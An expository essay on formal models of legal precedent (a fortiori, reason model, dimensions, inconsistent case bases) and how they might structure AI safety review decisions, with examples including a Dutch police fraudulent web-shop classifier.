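This is a worst-case assumption in the new case, where it makes the outcome harder to force, but in the precedent it makes the outcome easier to force. If we assume that the side that won the precedent had less in its favor and more against it than anyone recorded, then a weaker position was enough to win, and the precedent controls more cases. Van Woerkom justifies this by arguing that the decision-maker found the known facts sufficient, so the unknown ones shouldn't limit the precedent.

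That may be a fair way to read a court's decision, but unknowns in an old safety file deserve less trust. Suppose reviewers approved a system without checking whether it could break into computer networks, and tests show that a new system can. If the two are otherwise alike, van Woerkom's rule still forces approval, because the old file doesn't record that the first system lacked this ability. The old reviewers may never have thought about it. A safety reviewer would do better to treat unchecked hazards in the old file as absent and undocumented safeguards as present. The new system's hacking ability would then be a relevant difference that the reviewer had to address.

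Van Woerkom's reading would be right in some cases. Odekerken, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete cases*, also apply the outcome of an incomplete precedent to every way of filling in its missing facts. Odekerken (2024), in *Arguing with incomplete information*, explains that an analyst who records such a case is stating that the missing value doesn't matter. A reviewer can sensibly say that about some facts, so the file needs separate entries for "makes no difference" and "not checked".

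Two incomplete precedents can also conflict without anyone noticing. Van Woerkom calls such a pair an "inconsistency waiting to happen." Suppose one reviewer approves a system because its activity logs make up for its web access, and another refuses a system because its ability to run code outweighs the requirement that a person sign off on its actions. Neither reviewer records anything else. The decisions don't contradict each other, but under van Woerkom's rule, a new system with all four features must be both approved and refused.

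### Which missing facts are worth finding?

Checking facts takes time, and some facts can't affect the answer. Odekerken, Bex and Prakken identify the ones that can in *Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases* (2023). They call a case stable if the precedents give the same answer however the unknown facts turn out. In an unstable case, an unknown fact is relevant if establishing it could help make the case stable.

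Their example concerns web shops that may be fraudulent. A trustmark is a registration with a company that vouches for shops. A fake payment option is a safe way to pay that the site displays but that doesn't work. The fewer complaints there are, the better for the shop.

| Shop | Trustmark | Terms and conditions | Fake payment option | Complaints | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 | Trustworthy |
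| B | No | No | Yes | 5 | Not trustworthy |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | 2 | Not trustworthy |

Suppose a new shop has a trustmark, a page of terms and conditions, and four complaints. Nobody has tested its payment option. Shop A passed with a fake payment option and ten complaints, so the new shop passes, whatever a test would show. The case is stable, so the analyst can skip the test.

Another shop has no trustmark and six complaints. The analyst hasn't found any terms and conditions, but the site may have them. The payment option is again untested. If it is fake, shop C forces a verdict of "not trustworthy", with or without terms and conditions. If it isn't fake, none of the three precedents forces a verdict. The analyst should therefore try to pay and needn't look for the terms and conditions.

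A program can check whether the precedents force an outcome when some facts are unknown by testing only two combinations of those facts. It first fills in all the unknowns as badly as possible for the shop. If the precedents still force "trustworthy", no further information can change that. It then fills in the unknowns as well as possible and checks whether the precedents still force "not trustworthy". With six unknown features that each have six possible values, testing every combination would take 46,656 tests. The method requires each feature to have a single best and a single worst value, which is always true of factors that are simply present or absent.

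The first of these tests and van Woerkom's rule make the same worst-case assumption about the new case. So when the precedents are complete and the rule forces an outcome, the case is already stable for that outcome, even if many of its facts are still missing.

A safety reviewer could use this method to decide which tests to run first and to see when skipping a test depends on more than precedent. When Anthropic left out the expert sessions on novel weapons for Claude Opus 5, it relied on the earlier assessment of Claude Mythos 5 and on its judgment that Opus 5 was weaker in this area. For the case to be stable, Opus 5 would have to stay below the threshold however badly the sessions went. The assessment of Mythos 5 could guarantee that only if Mythos 5 had stayed below the threshold despite equally bad results. Anthropic was predicting that the sessions wouldn't reveal anything worse. That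 prediction may have been good, but the evidence for it came from the other tests of Opus 5.

### The Dutch police's web-shop checker

The web shop example simplifies a real application. The Dutch police receive tens of thousands of complaints about online trade fraud every year, many of them about shops that failed to deliver. Some of these shops are fraudulent, while others had trouble with a delivery company. No legal rule defines a fraudulent shop, so analysts compare each one with shops they have judged before. The judgment matters because the police have fraudulent shops taken offline and can put honest ones on a list of trusted sellers.

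*Towards Transparent Human-in-the-Loop Classification of Fraudulent Web Shops* (Odekerken and Bex, 2020) describes a program to help with this work, which was still being introduced at the time. Odekerken gives a fuller account. The analyst enters a shop's web address, and the program downloads its pages and looks for relevant features, sometimes using information from outside organizations. A set of rules then determines which factors are present. The program compares these factors with those of earlier shops and advises the analyst that the shop is honest, that it is fraudulent, or that the case is undecided. It uses a somewhat simplified form of the a fortiori model.

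The rules exist partly because the program can misread a page. For example, it may detect a trustmark logo on a shop's site, while the trustmark company reports that the shop isn't registered. This indicates that the shop is misusing the logo, which is strong evidence that it isn't honest. But the analyst may look at the page and see that the image isn't a trustmark logo. The analyst's observation then overrides the program's, which removes the factor and may change the advice.

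A sample explanation from the program is that a shop seems honest because its Chamber of Commerce number exists and its VAT number is valid, which was also true of an earlier shop that the police had cleared. According to the same explanation, the advice would change if payments went to a foreign bank account, which the analyst can check by making a payment. I expect this last part to be especially useful to a reviewer, because it turns a general warning about missing evidence into a specific test.

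A human analyst checks every piece of advice, because a wrong verdict can close an honest business. Odekerken worries that analysts may come to trust the program too much, and the suggested checks are partly meant to keep them involved. Odekerken also reports that analysts agree with about 85 percent of the advice from another police system, which handles fraud complaints from the public. That system applies legal rules, so the figure isn't evidence for using precedents. *An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law*, by Nouwens, Borg and Prakken, describes a separate experiment with case-based reasoning as an aid for medical experts who decide whether people are fit to drive.

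When the precedents don't force a verdict on a shop, the analyst can choose either verdict and add the case to the case base, where it may settle later cases. If some facts are still unknown, *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete information for human-in-the-loop decision support* (2024) offers another way to check whether a verdict would contradict earlier cases.

Sometimes the analyst disagrees with a verdict that the precedents force. Distinguishing is then impossible, because there is no relevant difference to point to. Odekerken and colleagues give the analyst four options:

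- Leave the new decision out of the case base.
- Remove the precedents that force the other verdict.
- Correct the recorded facts of those precedents.
- Correct the recorded facts of the new case.

Removing a precedent is much like overruling it. Leaving out the new decision keeps the case base consistent but hides the disagreement from the next analyst. Correcting the facts is the right response to a factual mistake, but it is also the easiest way to avoid a precedent that blocks a preferred verdict. A safety reviewer who corrects the facts in an old file should therefore have to show what new evidence justified the change.

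## What the stated reasons of an earlier decision add

The a fortiori model uses only the facts and the outcome of a precedent. But judges usually give a reason too, and it often leaves out some of the facts that helped the winner. If a judge ruled for a plaintiff because the defendant had deceived them, a later judge may wonder whether the plaintiff's security measures mattered. The reason model uses the stated reason to answer such questions. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond proposed the underlying idea in 2005, and *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (Horty 2011) turned it into a logic.

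### From a reason to a ranking

In the reason model, a judge decides for one side and states a reason, which consists of one or more factors that favor that side. The other side usually has factors in its favor too, and the judge's decision implies that the stated reason outweighs all of them together. Later judges may make any decision that doesn't contradict this ranking or the rankings from other precedents.

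To write this in symbols, let r(c) be the stated reason in precedent c, so that r(c) is a subset of pro(c). Let U be a set of factors that favor the losing side and V a set of factors that favor the winning side. Precedent c ranks U below V when

U ⊆ con(c) and r(c) ⊆ V

Here U ⊆ con(c) means that the loser had every factor in U and still lost, and r(c) ⊆ V means that V contains the whole stated reason. V can also contain other factors, because more factors for the winner shouldn't weaken its position.

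The remaining definitions, which Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, restates, build on this ranking:

- A case base ranks U below V if at least one of its cases does.
- A case base is consistent if it never ranks U below V and also V below U.
- A judge may decide a new case for a given side and a given reason if the case base is still consistent after the decision joins it.
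- An outcome is forced if the judge may not decide for the other side for any reason.

In the trade-secret example, the plaintiff in c1 had two factors in their favor, deception and security measures. Suppose the judge gave only the deception as the reason. Then c1 ranks deception above the defendant's two factors, disclosure and availability elsewhere. In a new case, the defendant also deceived the plaintiff, the plaintiff had disclosed the secret, and no other factors are present. A judge who ruled for the defendant would have to give the disclosure as the reason, which would rank disclosure above deception. That contradicts c1, so the judge has to rule for the plaintiff. In the a fortiori model, the judge could have ruled either way, because the new plaintiff took no security measures.

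As Prakken shows, a precedent in a consistent case base forces its outcome in a new case f when

r(c) ⊆ pro(f) and con(f) ⊆ con(c)

The only change from the a fortiori model is that r(c) replaces pro(c). The table shows the effect on a few new cases if c1 is the only precedent.

| Factors in the new case | A fortiori model | Reason model, if the reason in c1 was deception |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived, security measures, disclosed | Plaintiff must win | Plaintiff must win |
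| Deceived, disclosed | Open | Plaintiff must win |
| Deceived, disclosed, reverse-engineerable | Open | Open |
| Security measures, disclosed | Open | Open |

Of the 64 possible combinations of factors, c1 now settles 16 instead of 8. The third row is still open, even though the defendant deceived the plaintiff there too, because the product in c1 wasn't reverse-engineerable and the judge never had to weigh deception against reverse-engineerability.

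If a judge lists every factor that helped the winner, r(c) is the same as pro(c) and the two models agree. The more factors the stated reason includes, the fewer later cases it controls. Suppose a reviewer approves an AI system with web access because it has a request filter, activity logs and a person who signs off on purchases. If the reviewer writes down only the filter, the next reviewer must approve a system with web access that has a filter but no logs or purchase sign-off, which is probably more than the first reviewer meant to allow. If the reviewer lists all three safeguards, the approval carries over only to systems that have all three. A reviewer who doesn't know which safeguards made the difference should list them all.

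The model also limits the reasons that a later judge may give, even when the outcome is open. In an example from Mullins, an airline refuses to let a passenger bring a pet crocodile on board, and the passenger claims discrimination. The crocodile is restrained by a leash or cage, which favors the passenger, but the judge rules for the airline because the animal is a safety or hygiene risk. The next passenger has an assistance dog, which is also restrained and poses a risk. The judge in this case may rule for the passenger because the dog is an assistance animal, but not because it is restrained, since the first judge already decided that the risk outweighs the restraint.

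A safety reviewer would be under the same limit. If the stated reason for an earlier approval also applies to the new system, a reviewer who wants to refuse it has to give a reason that includes at least one hazard the approved system didn't have.

### Why a judge may narrow a rule only in some ways

Lawyers often describe a precedent as a rule. On this description, the judge in c1 laid down the rule that a plaintiff wins if the defendant deceived them, and later judges may add exceptions. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, building on work by A. W. B. Simpson, set out two conditions in 1979 that the exceptions have to meet:

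- The later court may only add restrictions to the rule.
- The restricted rule must still give the original outcome in the case that introduced it, and in every other case in which a court relied on it.

Jack's exception for unfinished homework met both conditions, while one for unfinished dinner would have failed the second. But it isn't obvious why a court should obey these conditions. A court narrows a rule to improve it, and it might think of an even better rule that breaks the conditions.

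Horty answers that a court that respects the earlier rankings will meet Raz's conditions anyway. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), he proves that a court that narrows rules under those conditions may make exactly the decisions that the reason model allows.

Raz's conditions on changing a precedent's rule exclude the same reasons as the reason model does. Suppose the rule from precedent c is "if r(c), the plaintiff wins." The rule applies to a new case, but the judge wants to rule for the defendant because of a set of factors R. The judge has to change the rule to "if r(c), the plaintiff wins, unless R." If all of R was already present in c, the plaintiff in c would lose under the changed rule, which Raz's conditions don't allow. In the reason model, the new decision ranks r(c) below R. This contradicts c only if c ranks R below r(c), which it does exactly when all of R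 was already present in c.

When Jo let Emma stay up because she was nine, Jo ranked being nine above an unfinished dinner. If Jack sent Max to bed because of the dinner, he would reverse that ranking. But Jo never had to rank being nine against unfinished homework, so Jack is free to send Max to bed because of the homework. That decision would then bind Jo too. If Emma asked again tomorrow with her homework undone and only her age and her chores in her favor, Jo would have to say no.

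Horty sees courts as building a shared ranking of reasons in this way, each adding a piece when a case requires it. The ranking depends partly on who decides first. If Jack had decided first, and had thought dinner more important than age, Jo would have had to go along with that. Horty claims only that this is one sensible way for people with different values to reach a common ranking, not that it finds the best one. Safety reviewers therefore have reason to take special care with the first decision about a new kind of hazard.

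### Distinguishing, reinterpreting and overruling

In the reason model, a judge who distinguishes a precedent adds a new decision with its own rankings and leaves all the old rankings in place, while a judge who overrules a precedent removes it, along with every ranking that no other case supports. This difference is harder to see if judges distinguish a precedent by rewriting its rule, because distinguishing then looks like a mild form of overruling.

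Distinguishing therefore leaves later judges with less freedom overall. Once the passenger with the assistance dog has won, the case base ranks the safety or hygiene risk below being an assistance animal. If another passenger has an assistance dog that poses a risk and isn't on a leash, that passenger must win, whereas before the second decision the judge could have ruled either way.

Courts can also avoid a precedent through what Mullins calls restrictive reinterpretation, which falls between distinguishing and overruling. A judge who wants to keep the unleashed dog off the plane could note that the earlier dog was on a leash, and read the earlier decision as if its reason had been "an assistance animal on a leash." English law once had a rule that an employer wasn't liable when one employee injured another. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, avoided this rule by reading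 the earlier cases as covering only employees in the same enterprise or activity.

Some legal scholars treat reinterpretation as another kind of distinguishing, since in both the judge points to a difference between the two cases. But reinterpretation removes a ranking. Once the judge adds the leash to the old reason, the case base no longer ranks the risk below being an assistance animal. Horty therefore regards this as overruling in disguise. Mullins mostly agrees but calls it "constrained overruling," because the judge can't change the outcome of the old case or add a factor that wasn't present in it.

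A judge could avoid the problem by counting "not on a leash" as a factor in the airline's favor and then distinguishing the old case in the ordinary way. Mullins accepts that this works for leashes but not for every factor, since not having bribed anyone doesn't count in favor of a defendant in a trade-secret case.

If judges can reinterpret precedents freely, the stated reasons no longer matter. Judges could expand every stated reason to include all the factors that favored the winner, and Mullins proves that the reason model would then force exactly the same outcomes as the a fortiori model.

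Mullins suggests that only courts with the power to overrule should have the power to reinterpret. Other cases may also limit reinterpretation. Suppose another passenger had won because their dog was an assistance animal, and that dog had its own ticket but no leash. A court couldn't read both decisions as requiring a leash. It could read one as requiring a leash and the other as requiring a ticket, but Mullins thinks this would look opportunistic, even if no formal rule forbids it. The more often courts have relied on a reason in different circumstances, the harder that reason is to narrow.

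English courts rarely state explicitly which reason is binding, so later courts often have to work it out. A safety organization can instead require its reviewers to list the factors that make up the reason for each decision. It should probably also allow only people with the authority to withdraw an approval to rewrite the reason for it.

### Precedents as strict rules

Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, two American legal scholars, defend a stricter view, on which a court's rule controls every later case that it fits unless a court with the authority to do so overrules it. If the rule from c1 is that deceived plaintiffs win, then a deceived plaintiff wins even if anyone could have reverse-engineered the product.

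There are good arguments for having courts either follow a rule or overrule it openly, rather than make exceptions. People can plan around a rule only if it stays the same, and Simpson himself called it a paradox that courts keep rules for the sake of consistency yet change them from case to case. Exceptions are also very easy to find, because almost any two disputes differ somehow. In the reason model, a single new factor for the other side, however minor, is enough to free the judge from the rule unless another precedent prevents it. If a court that thinks a rule is bad said so and overruled it, everyone would know what the new rule was.

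The objection is at least as serious for safety reviews. Suppose a reviewer refuses a system because it can act on the internet without supervision. The developer adds one small safeguard and applies again. In the reason model, the next reviewer can approve the system by citing that safeguard as the reason. If the refusal had set a strict rule against unsupervised action on the internet, the reviewer would have to refuse again.

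According to Horty, the more common view among legal theorists is probably that courts may adapt a rule to fit a new case. Aristotle noted that general laws sometimes give wrong results because human circumstances vary so much, and he compared a good decree to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit a stone. If a defendant lied to get a "secret" that the plaintiff had already published in a newspaper, the plaintiff would win under the strict rule from c1, and a lower court couldn't avoid this because it has no power to overrule. Lower courts routinely distinguish higher courts' decisions, so a defender of strict rules has to call an ordinary part of the common law a mistake. Horty's equivalence result also somewhat weakens Simpson's paradox, since a court that changes a rule under Raz's conditions still has to respect the earlier rankings.

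Under the reason model, an exception also has broader effects than it seems to. A reviewer who approves the system because of the small safeguard decides that it outweighs the hazard of unsupervised action on the internet. Later reviewers then have to approve every system that has the safeguard and no hazards beyond those of the approved system. A reviewer who considers the next five applicants may decide that the safeguard doesn't justify approval.

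This answer is persuasive for courts, where the losing side can read the decision and cite it next time. It is weaker for a company that reviews its own systems, because earlier decisions constrain later reviewers only if somebody keeps a record of them and enforces them. For a few very serious hazards, a strict rule that only a senior body can change may be better.

### When precedents conflict

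So far the case base has been consistent, but real collections of decisions often aren't. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, give a simple trade-secret example:

| Factor | Favors | Case 1: plaintiff won | Case 2: defendant won | Case 3: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security measures | Plaintiff | present | present | present |
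| Deceived | Plaintiff | | present | present |
| Reverse-engineerable | Defendant | present | present | present |
| Disclosed | Defendant | present | | present |

The plaintiff in Case 2 had a stronger position than the plaintiff in Case 1 but lost. In the a fortiori model, Case 1 forces a win for the plaintiff in Case 3, and Case 2 forces a win for the defendant.

A conflict like this does even more damage in the reason model, where a judge may make a decision only if the case base is consistent afterwards. Adding a decision can't make an inconsistent case base consistent, so the judge isn't allowed to decide anything, even a case that shares no factors with the conflicting ones. Prakken points out that the usual definition then forces both outcomes. If a safety organization applied the definition literally, two conflicting approvals would make its whole archive useless.

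Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, works out a repair that Horty had suggested, which is to require only that judges add no new conflicts. Let inc(CB) be the set of all pairs of reasons that the case base CB ranks both ways. A judge may add the decision d if

inc(CB ∪ {d}) ⊆ inc(CB)

If the case base is consistent, inc(CB) is empty and this definition matches the original one. Canavotto proves that the judge always has at least one permitted decision, however many conflicts there are, so the precedents never force both outcomes at once.

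A judge can check whether a decision is permitted by looking for two kinds of precedent, which Canavotto calls defeaters and supporters. A defeater came out the other way and ranks the two stated reasons in the opposite order. A supporter came out the same way, for a reason that is part or all of the reason for the proposed decision, and its losing side had every factor that the losing side would have now. A decision is forbidden if it has a defeater and no supporter.

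Canavotto's example concerns people who moved abroad and asked their home country to stop treating them as resident there for income tax. Mr. A had a permanent job in the new country but had spent only a month there, and he lost because of the short stay. Mrs. B also had a permanent job and a one-month stay, as well as a bank account in the new country, and she won because of the job. The two decisions rank the job and the short stay in opposite orders.

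Mr. C has a permanent job abroad, has spent a month there and still owns a house at home. Mr. A's case is a defeater for a decision in Mr. C's favor, and Mrs. B's case isn't a supporter for one because she didn't own a house at home. Mr. C therefore has to lose, even though the precedents conflict on the job and the short stay.

The check is also quick, because Canavotto's method compares only the reasons and facts in the actual cases. For a case base of CATO's size, it needs fewer than 300 comparisons. Comparing every possible pair of opposing reasons would take about 67 million with CATO's 26 factors.

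In Case 3 of the trade-secret example, the repaired rule leaves the judge free to decide for either side. If we treat all the winner's factors as the stated reason in each precedent, a decision for either side based on all of that side's factors has one defeater and one supporter. When every possible decision contradicts some precedent, Canavotto suggests preferring a decision with fewer defeaters than its rival and at least as many supporters. That doesn't help here because the numbers are equal. Counting can also mislead, because a developer with twenty nearly identical approved releases would have twenty supporters for approving the next one, even if the reviewers thought hard only about the first.

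### Higher courts and later decisions

Courts have another way to settle such conflicts, which is to look at who made each decision and when. Di Florio and colleagues build this into a logic and test it on a made-up case before the English High Court. The High Court finds six relevant precedents, of which the plaintiff won four:

| Precedent, oldest first | Winner | Does it bind the High Court? |
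|---|---|---|
| 1, Supreme Court | Plaintiff | No, the Supreme Court overruled it in the third case |
| 2, a court below the Supreme Court | Plaintiff | Yes |
| 3, Supreme Court | Defendant | Yes |
| 4, a court below the Supreme Court | Plaintiff | No, the court ignored the third case, which it had to follow |
| 5, County Court | Defendant | No, County Courts can't bind the High Court |
| 6, County Court | Plaintiff | No, for the same reason |

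Two binding precedents remain, and they conflict. Di Florio and colleagues then apply the American courts' principle that the most recent decision of the highest court prevails. The Supreme Court's decision in the third case outranks the decision in the second, so the defendant wins, even though defendants won only two of the six precedents.

Lawyers say that a court which disregards a binding precedent, as in the fourth case, has decided *per incuriam*, or "through lack of care." A court may go against a precedent if a court with the power to overrule it had already done so. But the overruling doesn't count if the overruling court itself ignored a binding precedent, so the logic has to trace each chain of decisions back to its beginning. The logic also requires a lower court to follow a higher court's decision even if the higher court made it *per incuriam*.

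Gabriel Broughton already added levels of courts to the formal models in 2019. According to Di Florio and colleagues, Broughton treats precedents from higher courts as more binding than a court's own. But in this model, if any court in the collection has violated a higher court's precedent, precedent can't force an outcome in any new case. Di Florio and colleagues instead discard the faulty decision, which seems much better for a safety archive, where one reviewer's mistake shouldn't release everyone else from the earlier decisions.

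Their principle can still leave a tie when two courts at the same level reach opposite decisions at about the same time, and both outcomes then remain available. Di Florio and colleagues suggest that decisions from the same day or week can count as simultaneous, because the second court may have had no chance to read the first court's decision. AI companies sometimes release models so close together that their reviewers could have the same problem.

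To use these rules, a safety organization would first have to decide who outranks whom. If a regulator outranks a company's own reviewers, the regulator's refusal of a system prevails over the company's later approval. Between decisions at the same level, the newer one usually rests on better tests and more experience. But if reviewers are under pressure to approve, each decision may be a little more lenient than the last, and a rule that favors the newest decision would favor the most lenient one. The organization could guard against this by letting a later decision replace an earlier one only if the reviewer names the earlier decision and explains what was wrong with it.

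## Differences of degree

Reviewers can become far more lenient without any factor changing. Suppose they approve an AI agent that works unsupervised for ten minutes at a time. The next version works alone for an hour, and the one after that for a week. If "works unsupervised" is a yes-or-no factor, all three versions have it. Under the a fortiori model, reviewers who approved the first version must then approve the other two, provided nothing else has changed for the worse.

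Splitting the factor in two helps a little. Early work on a standard example about taxpayers who move abroad used the factors "long duration" and "short duration." Bench-Capon's *Some Observations on Modelling Case Based Reasoning With Formal Argument Models* points out that somebody then has to decide where a short stay ends, which may be the very question the parties are arguing about. Sometimes the law sets a clear limit, but often there is none until courts have decided cases on either side of it. The limit can also depend on other facts, as the British pension age did in 1999, when it was 60 for women and 65 for men. Once "long" has replaced the number of months, a lawyer can no longer argue that if 12 months is enough, 11 must be too.

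### The a fortiori rule for dimensions

A model can instead record the degree itself, as HYPO did with its dimensions. HYPO used them to generate arguments, while Horty and Prakken use them to work out which decisions a precedent forces. In their models, a dimension is a set of values ordered by how strongly each favors one side, and the order is reversed for the other side.

The a fortiori rule barely changes: the new case must be at least as favorable to the precedent's outcome on every dimension. To write this in symbols, let v(d, c) be the value of dimension d in precedent c, and v(d, f) its value in the new case f. Let s be the side that won the precedent, and write x ≤ₛ y if y favors s at least as strongly as x does. Then c forces a win for s in f when

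v(d, c) ≤ₛ v(d, f) for every dimension d

The relevant differences are the dimensions that fail this test:

D(c, f) = {d : v(d, c) ≰ₛ v(d, f)}

If nobody has ranked two values, neither is at least as favorable as the other, so the difference between them counts. The rule also needs a value for every dimension in every case, which Prakken calls a genuine limitation.

Prakken's trade-secret example is more informative when some features have degrees. Security measures have four levels, from worst to best for the plaintiff: minimal measures, controlled access to the premises, restricted entry for visitors, and restricted entry for employees. Disclosure is the number of outsiders who learned the secret. The other four features remain yes-or-no.

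| Dimension | c1: plaintiff won | c2: defendant won | F1: undecided | Is F1 weaker than c1 for the plaintiff? | Is F1 weaker than c2 for the defendant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived | Yes | No | No | **Yes** | No |
| Bribed | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Security measures | Visitors' entry restricted | Minimal | Access to premises controlled | **Yes** | **Yes** |
| Obtainable elsewhere | Yes | Yes | No | No | **Yes** |
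| Reverse-engineerable | No | No | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| Outsiders told | 10 | 5 | 20 | **Yes** | No |

The orderings therefore give

D(c1, F1) = {deceived, security measures, reverse-engineerable, outsiders told}

D(c2, F1) = {security measures, obtainable elsewhere}

(Prakken prints shorter lists, with only the deception and the security measures for c1 and only the security measures for c2, but the orderings yield the longer ones.)

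Neither precedent forces an outcome, just as when all the features were factors, but F1 is now further from c1. The factors showed only that both plaintiffs had taken security measures and disclosed the secret, so the defendant could not use either fact to distinguish the cases. Now that these features have degrees, the defendant can point out that the plaintiff in F1 took weaker measures than the plaintiff in c1 and told twice as many people.

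Recording degrees also makes precedents easier to avoid. A plaintiff who matched c1 in everything else but had told 11 outsiders instead of 10 could no longer rely on it. Bench-Capon and Atkinson object in *Dimensions and Precedential Constraint* (2023) that the law doesn't concern itself with trifles. In CATO, the number of outsiders told makes no difference, but disclosure in a public forum counts as a separate, stronger factor.

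Test scores would raise the same problem. Claude Opus 5 did slightly better than Claude Mythos 5 on the virology test, and if that score were a dimension, this tiny difference alone would mean that the assessment of Mythos 5 did not require the same finding for Opus 5. Reviewers could group scores into bands wide enough to cover chance variation between test runs, but they would then be choosing cut-offs again.

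### Thresholds as stated reasons

The tax example shows what a court's stated reason can add. A taxpayer has moved abroad for a time, and a court must decide whether their fiscal domicile, the country that may tax them as a resident, has changed. A longer stay and a larger share of income earned abroad both favor change. In the precedent, the taxpayer stayed abroad for 30 months and earned 60 percent of their income there, and the court found that their domicile had changed. The new taxpayer stayed for 24 months and earned 75 percent abroad.

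The a fortiori model leaves the new case open because 24 months is less than 30. But suppose the earlier court had said that a stay of 12 months is enough for someone who earns 60 percent of their income abroad. The new taxpayer easily meets both conditions, and it seems strange that a later judge could ignore what the earlier court said.

In one of Prakken's models, the judge can't. A decision comes with a rule that sets a value on every dimension. No value in the rule may be more favorable to the winner than the actual value in the case. If R(d) is the rule's value for dimension d, the precedent forces its outcome when

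R(d) ≤ₛ v(d, f) for every dimension d

The rule here sets thresholds of 12 months and 60 percent, so the precedent requires a finding of change. If a court sets every threshold at the value in its own case, the model produces the same results as the a fortiori model.

Earlier decisions limit the thresholds that a court may set. Suppose another court has found no change, under a rule that covers anyone with a stay of 8 months or less and at most 60 percent of their income from abroad. A third taxpayer has stayed for 15 months and earned 60 percent abroad, so the first precedent requires a finding of change. If the court announced that 7 months is enough for change at 60 percent, a later case with 8 months and 60 percent would require findings of both change and no change. The court can avoid this conflict by choosing a threshold between 9 and 15 months.

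### How Horty's reason model collapsed

Horty found a surprising problem when he added dimensions to the reason model in *Reasoning with dimensions and magnitudes* (2019). In his version, a reason compares the facts with a reference value. For example, a court might find change because the stay lasted at least 12 months, or no change because it lasted at most 24 months.

Suppose the court in the 30-month precedent gave "at least 12 months" as its reason. The judge in the 24-month case wants to rule against change and gives "no more than 24 months" as the reason, which ranks it above "at least 12 months." This would contradict the precedent only if the earlier court had ranked the two reasons the other way around. It hadn't, because the first taxpayer stayed for 30 months and "no more than 24 months" didn't apply. The judge may therefore rule against change, even though a 24-month stay meets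 the 12-month threshold.

The same move works whenever the a fortiori model leaves a judge free to reject an outcome. The new case must then be weaker than each precedent for that outcome on at least one dimension. The judge picks one such weakness for each precedent and combines them into a single reason. No precedent satisfies the whole reason, because each fails the part that the judge wrote for it. So no earlier court ranked another reason above it, and the new decision contradicts no precedent. Horty proves in this way that, with dimensions and a consistent case base, the reason model never forces an outcome that the a fortiori model leaves open. The reverse also holds, so the two models force the same outcomes.

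This can't happen with factors, because a factor that favors the plaintiff can never be a reason to rule for the defendant, however weak it is. Horty shows the contrast by rewriting a factor example in terms of dimensions. His example has the same structure as the version of c1 where the judge gave only the deception as the reason. There, a later plaintiff who was deceived but had taken no security measures still had to win if disclosure was the only factor against them. If we instead treat the plaintiff's whole set of factors as one dimension, on which deception alone ranks below deception with security measures, the later judge can rule for the defendant because the plaintiff has nothing stronger than deception.

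Horty offers two repairs in the same paper. The first requires the judge's reason to use different dimensions from those in any opposing rule that applies to the case. Once a precedent's rule about months applies, the judge can't answer it with another threshold in months. In the 24-month case, only income is left, and the new taxpayer's income favors change more strongly than the first taxpayer's did, so the judge has to find change.

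The second repair is to limit courts to acceptable reasons, for example those that use only salient values such as whole years. A judge who faces a 26-month stay then can't say "no more than 26 months." The next available limit is 36 months, which the 30-month stay in the precedent also satisfied, so the judge is bound. But a judge who faces a 24-month stay can still say "no more than 24 months." The repair's effect depends on which values are salient and where the cases fall relative to them.

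*Modifying the reason model* (Horty, 2020) then changed the model to keep it distinct from the a fortiori model. According to Prakken, the revised version no longer lets the judge avoid the precedent's constraint in the 24-month case, though it still relies on reasons with reference values.

It is debatable whether the collapse is a defect. In *Dimensions and Values for Reasoning with Legal Cases*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson discuss a version in which the first taxpayer was away for 36 months and the court found change because the absence was longer than a year. A second court applies a stricter standard and finds that 18 months is not enough because it is less than two years. Horty's original model allows the second decision. Adam Rigoni, a philosopher who also works on these models, objects that the first court had already said a year was enough. Bench-Capon and Atkinson say the two disagree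 because Rigoni treats that statement as the binding part of the decision, while Horty treats it as a side remark.

Rigoni's reading seems more natural for courts, since a court has the authority to decide how long is long enough. But if a safety reviewer tests an agent that works alone for ten minutes and writes that anything up to a day would be fine, that is a prediction about systems nobody has tested, and it may be false. The file should record the tested value and the threshold separately, with the evidence for the threshold. Without such evidence, the reviewer should treat the threshold as a side remark.

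### Switching points

*Representing dimensions within the reason model of precedent* (Rigoni 2018) avoids the collapse by turning values back into factors. Each dimension has values that favor one side, values that favor the other, and what Rigoni calls a switching point between them, which can be a range of values that favor neither side. In Prakken's illustration, a stay of 18 months or more favors change and a stay of 6 months or less favors no change. For income, the limits are 60 percent and 30 percent. A judge can no longer cite a 24-month stay as a reason against change, because 24 months favors change.

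Unlike ordinary factors, dimensions can favor a side more or less strongly, so a 27-month stay is a stronger reason for change than a 24-month stay. In Prakken's example, the first taxpayer was abroad for 30 months, earned 75 percent of their income there and kept a house at home, which counted against change. The court found change because the stay was at least 24 months. The next taxpayer was abroad for 27 months, earned 50 percent there and also kept a house. The case for change is now weaker on two dimensions, so the a fortiori model leaves the decision open. In a model with switching points, the precedent requires a finding of change, because 27 months satisfies the court's stated reason, the court had already held that this reason outweighed the house, and 50 percent favors neither side. If the second taxpayer had earned only 25 percent abroad, the judge would have had a new reason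 against change and could have decided either way.

Somebody has to draw these lines in advance for all cases, which is difficult. Prakken asks whether 30 months and 60 percent both favored change in a case that ended in change, or whether one of them outweighed the other. It's hard to say, and the answer may vary with the circumstances. For example, Bench-Capon and Atkinson imagine that British citizens might need a longer absence than foreigners who had been working in Britain on a long posting. But nobody disputes that a longer stay favors change more than a shorter one.

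Prakken therefore proposes another model that needs only the orderings and the courts' rules. A rule may leave out some dimensions, and the precedent forces its outcome in any new case that satisfies the rule on the dimensions it includes. If the rule is only that 12 months is enough, the precedent forces change for a taxpayer with 24 months and 50 percent, even though that taxpayer's case is weaker than the first taxpayer's on both dimensions.

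Prakken acknowledges that a later judge might reasonably want to treat the lower income as an exception, but the obvious ways to allow this don't work well. If a judge can make an exception whenever the new case is weaker on a dimension outside the rule, the model turns back into the one with a value on every dimension. If any value on such a dimension can justify an exception, a judge could avoid following the precedent even when the new taxpayer earned more abroad.

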